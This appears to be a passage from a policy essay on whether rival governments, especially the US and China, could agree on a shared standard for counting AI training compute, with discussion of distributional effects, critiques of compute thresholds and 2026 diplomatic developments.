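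A developer that sells its models in the EU, California and New York could keep one set of records for all three, even if no government signed a treaty limiting compute. Readers could also compare developers' public claims more easily. In the worked example, the broadest convention gives a total about seven times the pre-training compute. If a company announced 10^26 operations without naming its convention, the pre-training run could therefore have been as small as 1.4 × 10^25.

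Misunderstandings of this size could matter between rivals. If American officials read such an announcement as describing a pre-training run of 10^26, they might conclude that China was far more advanced than it really was and press American companies to go faster. Bucknall and colleagues list reducing this kind of uncertainty among the reasons rivals cooperate.

But most of these benefits do not require a rival's participation. The European Commission did not need China's agreement for its counting rules, and Chinese companies that offer models in the EU must follow the same law. Europe and the American states could agree on common definitions much faster on their own. Many companies also keep their compute totals secret, and a voluntary standard would not make them publish.

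Without a treaty, China's participation would mainly help prepare for one. Officials would learn how the other side counts, and a later negotiation could start from definitions that both had tested. This preparation has some value, since the dispute over Soviet test yields dragged on partly because the US and Soviet governments exchanged calibration data so late. But the benefit is smaller than that of a standard both countries use right away.

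A voluntary standard might also create obligations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a World Trade Organization agreement requires countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. The agreement covers trade in goods, so it may not apply to a rule about AI models, but governments would be wise to settle that question before they adopt a standard they regard as harmless.

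### Who gains from each rule

No set of counting rules treats all developers alike. The table shows who would report lower totals under some of the disputed rules.

| Rule | Whose totals it lowers |
|---|---|
| Weight operations by bits | Developers that train at low precision |
| Leave out the teacher's training | Developers that distil their own or other companies' models |
| Leave out generating synthetic data | Developers that generate much of their data |
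| Leave out recomputation | Developers whose chips have little memory |
| Exempt other developers' open models | Companies that build on free models |

Bit-weighting would currently favour American companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The H200 is from the same generation as the H100 and lacks the fast 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newer chips. If an American company trains a model with 10^25 operations at 4 bits and a Chinese company trains the same model at 8 bits, both report 10^25 when every operation counts equally. With bit-weighting, the American company reports 2.5 × 10^24 and the Chinese company reports 5 × 10^24.

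Counting a teacher model's training compute toward its student's total would look like a rule aimed at China, because American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models. It would also affect American companies, since Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on data from GPT-4o and Meta has used its own large models as teachers.

A delegation could also press for an exemption that only its own developers planned to use, such as one for synthetic data that they publish just before training.

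Such contests have happened in standards bodies before. Bucknall and colleagues cite the International Telecommunication Union, where Chinese companies and officials pushed through standards that suited them. China could then use the trade agreement on international standards to justify enforcing them on foreign companies in its market. But they regard such misuse as the exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well. They also warn that protocols can become more political than other research, which can lower their scientific quality.

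A ledger would reduce some of the pressure, since each country could decide for itself which lines to count. The definitions of the lines would still favour someone, but it is hard to predict whom in three years. In 2024 almost nobody would have fought over whether to count reinforcement learning. A year later it made up about a fifth of the compute for some reasoning models. Delegations have more reason to choose a sensible rule when they can't predict which one will help them. This is an argument for starting joint work before a shared limit exists.

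So the claim of neutrality is too strong. It is more defensible to say that the likely advantages are modest and hard to predict, and that they favor different countries and different groups within each country.

### Whether training compute is worth counting

Even a safe and neutral standard would be wasted effort if it measured the wrong thing. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made this case in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were short-sighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

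One reason is that training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^25 operations to train in 2026 would take 3.3 × 10^24 in 2027 and 1.1 × 10^24 in 2028. The later versions would be just as capable but far below the EU threshold.

The largest developers also keep spending more on compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Kumar and Manning expect the number covered to grow faster each year, and warn that this could strain regulators and burden developers. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models trained with little compute while covering many that are no longer near the frontier.

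Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect measure and defend it as one tool among many. They consider it misguided to argue over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods:

Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency is set to 1 in 2026, it would be 3 in 2027 at the assumed rate. The model that took 3.3 × 10^24 operations would then have an effective compute of 10^25 and stay at the threshold. A counting standard would supply the number of operations, but efficiency is much harder to agree on because it depends on methods that companies keep secret and differs from one skill to another.

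The Joint Research Centre study suggests another answer, a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If better methods spread to every developer, they don't change which models are the largest, so this threshold would still pick out the most advanced ones. It would work well for watching the frontier, but poorly for catching every model that could, say, help someone build a biological weapon, since that ability would need less compute each year while the threshold went up.

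The other large problem is inference, or running the finished model. A model can solve harder problems if it works on them for longer, which adds nothing to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that working for longer could make a model below a threshold as powerful as models above it. It reproduces results in which performance kept improving as compute rose 10,000-fold.

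Adding inference to the count would not solve this. A model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^14 operations to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. Working through 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10^18, a tiny fraction of a training run of 10^25 operations. A million such answers would take 2 × 10^24. The total would depend on how many questions users asked, which does not affect the model's ability to solve any one of them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* makes the same point about thresholds that depend on use and tentatively suggests adding a second, lower threshold for some systems.

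Extra inference has limits too, because performance often levels off and getting past that point takes a lot of research. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* questions whether a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Models have generally needed reinforcement learning to benefit from long reasoning, and a good convention would count the compute used for that training.

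The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the critics. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls improvements in algorithms the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute, and lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as other ways around a threshold. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which also suggests that a leading developer can keep releasing improved models without crossing the American threshold. The disclosure doesn't show whether Anthropic's strongest models crossed it.

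The count still has some value. A hundredfold difference in compute between two models from the same year probably indicates a large difference in capability, though we can infer little from a twofold difference. Pistillo and Villalobos call compute thresholds simple and clean but imprecise, which seems about right.

Hooker's criticism also targets thresholds, and a counting standard doesn't have to contain one. States that want to know how a rival uses its chips need a common unit whether or not compute predicts risk well, and the same definition of an operation works for inference. The more serious worry is that officials who have spent years agreeing on a number will rely on it too much. A standard could warn against this by stating that the count measures the size of a training effort, not the danger of a model.

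### Where governments stand

No government seems to have proposed working with a rival on a standard for counting training compute. The United States and China began talks about AI in 2026, but the talks were on other subjects.

American and Chinese officials met in September, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Roytburg called the meeting their first AI dialogue, although Bucknall and colleagues mention an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

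During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls it artificial intelligence throughout *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

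Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of an "AI incident" among the protocols that rivals could work on. The two governments therefore already need to agree on what a technical term means, and doing so would be useful practice for defining operations and training runs.

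Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges are riskier than work on counting by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, because evaluations can involve sensitive knowledge and techniques that improve a model. Governments may reasonably accept the extra risk, since tests assess what a model can do, while a compute count is only an indirect indicator of it.

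In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out.

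China is the more receptive of the two in its public statements. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, EconoTimes reported. Pistillo and Villalobos note that a group of influential Chinese scholars has also advocated compute thresholds. But a general call for standards is easy to make and doesn't show that China would accept any particular rule or disclose its own figures.

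The American position is harder to reconcile with joint standards. At the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported instead that he opposed "globalist" regulation, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). An objection to "globalist" rules would apply more directly to an international standard than an objection to strict ones.

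A counting standard restricts nobody, so the administration could support one without contradicting either version. But a standard would make limits easier to write and enforce. A government that wants no limits therefore has a reason to avoid working on one, much as some American officials in the 1980s found the dispute over measuring nuclear tests convenient.

Chip policy makes cooperation even harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. While that policy lasts, China has good reason to hide how much computing power it has and where.

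Other governments have gone further in calling for international oversight. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders or foreign ministers from 18 other countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. By 25 September, 26 countries supported it, not including the United States or China, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

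Under the appeal's proposals, companies would test models before deployment and let independent evaluators examine them, while governments would coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Members of the United Nations would also explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would be a natural place for a counting standard, but the appeal refers to capability thresholds and never to compute.

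Finland and Norway have kept working on the subject. In Paris on 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and AI companies in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige (2026) reported in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. Three days later, Norway and Britain signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers compute, AI security and international governance. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

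Scientists have come closer to the subject than governments have. At an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice, Chinese and Western academics named research on verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. Academics could draft definitions and compare counts of open models without waiting for their governments, but they could not commit any company to using the results.

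Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business officials have mentioned for that meeting is about tariffs.
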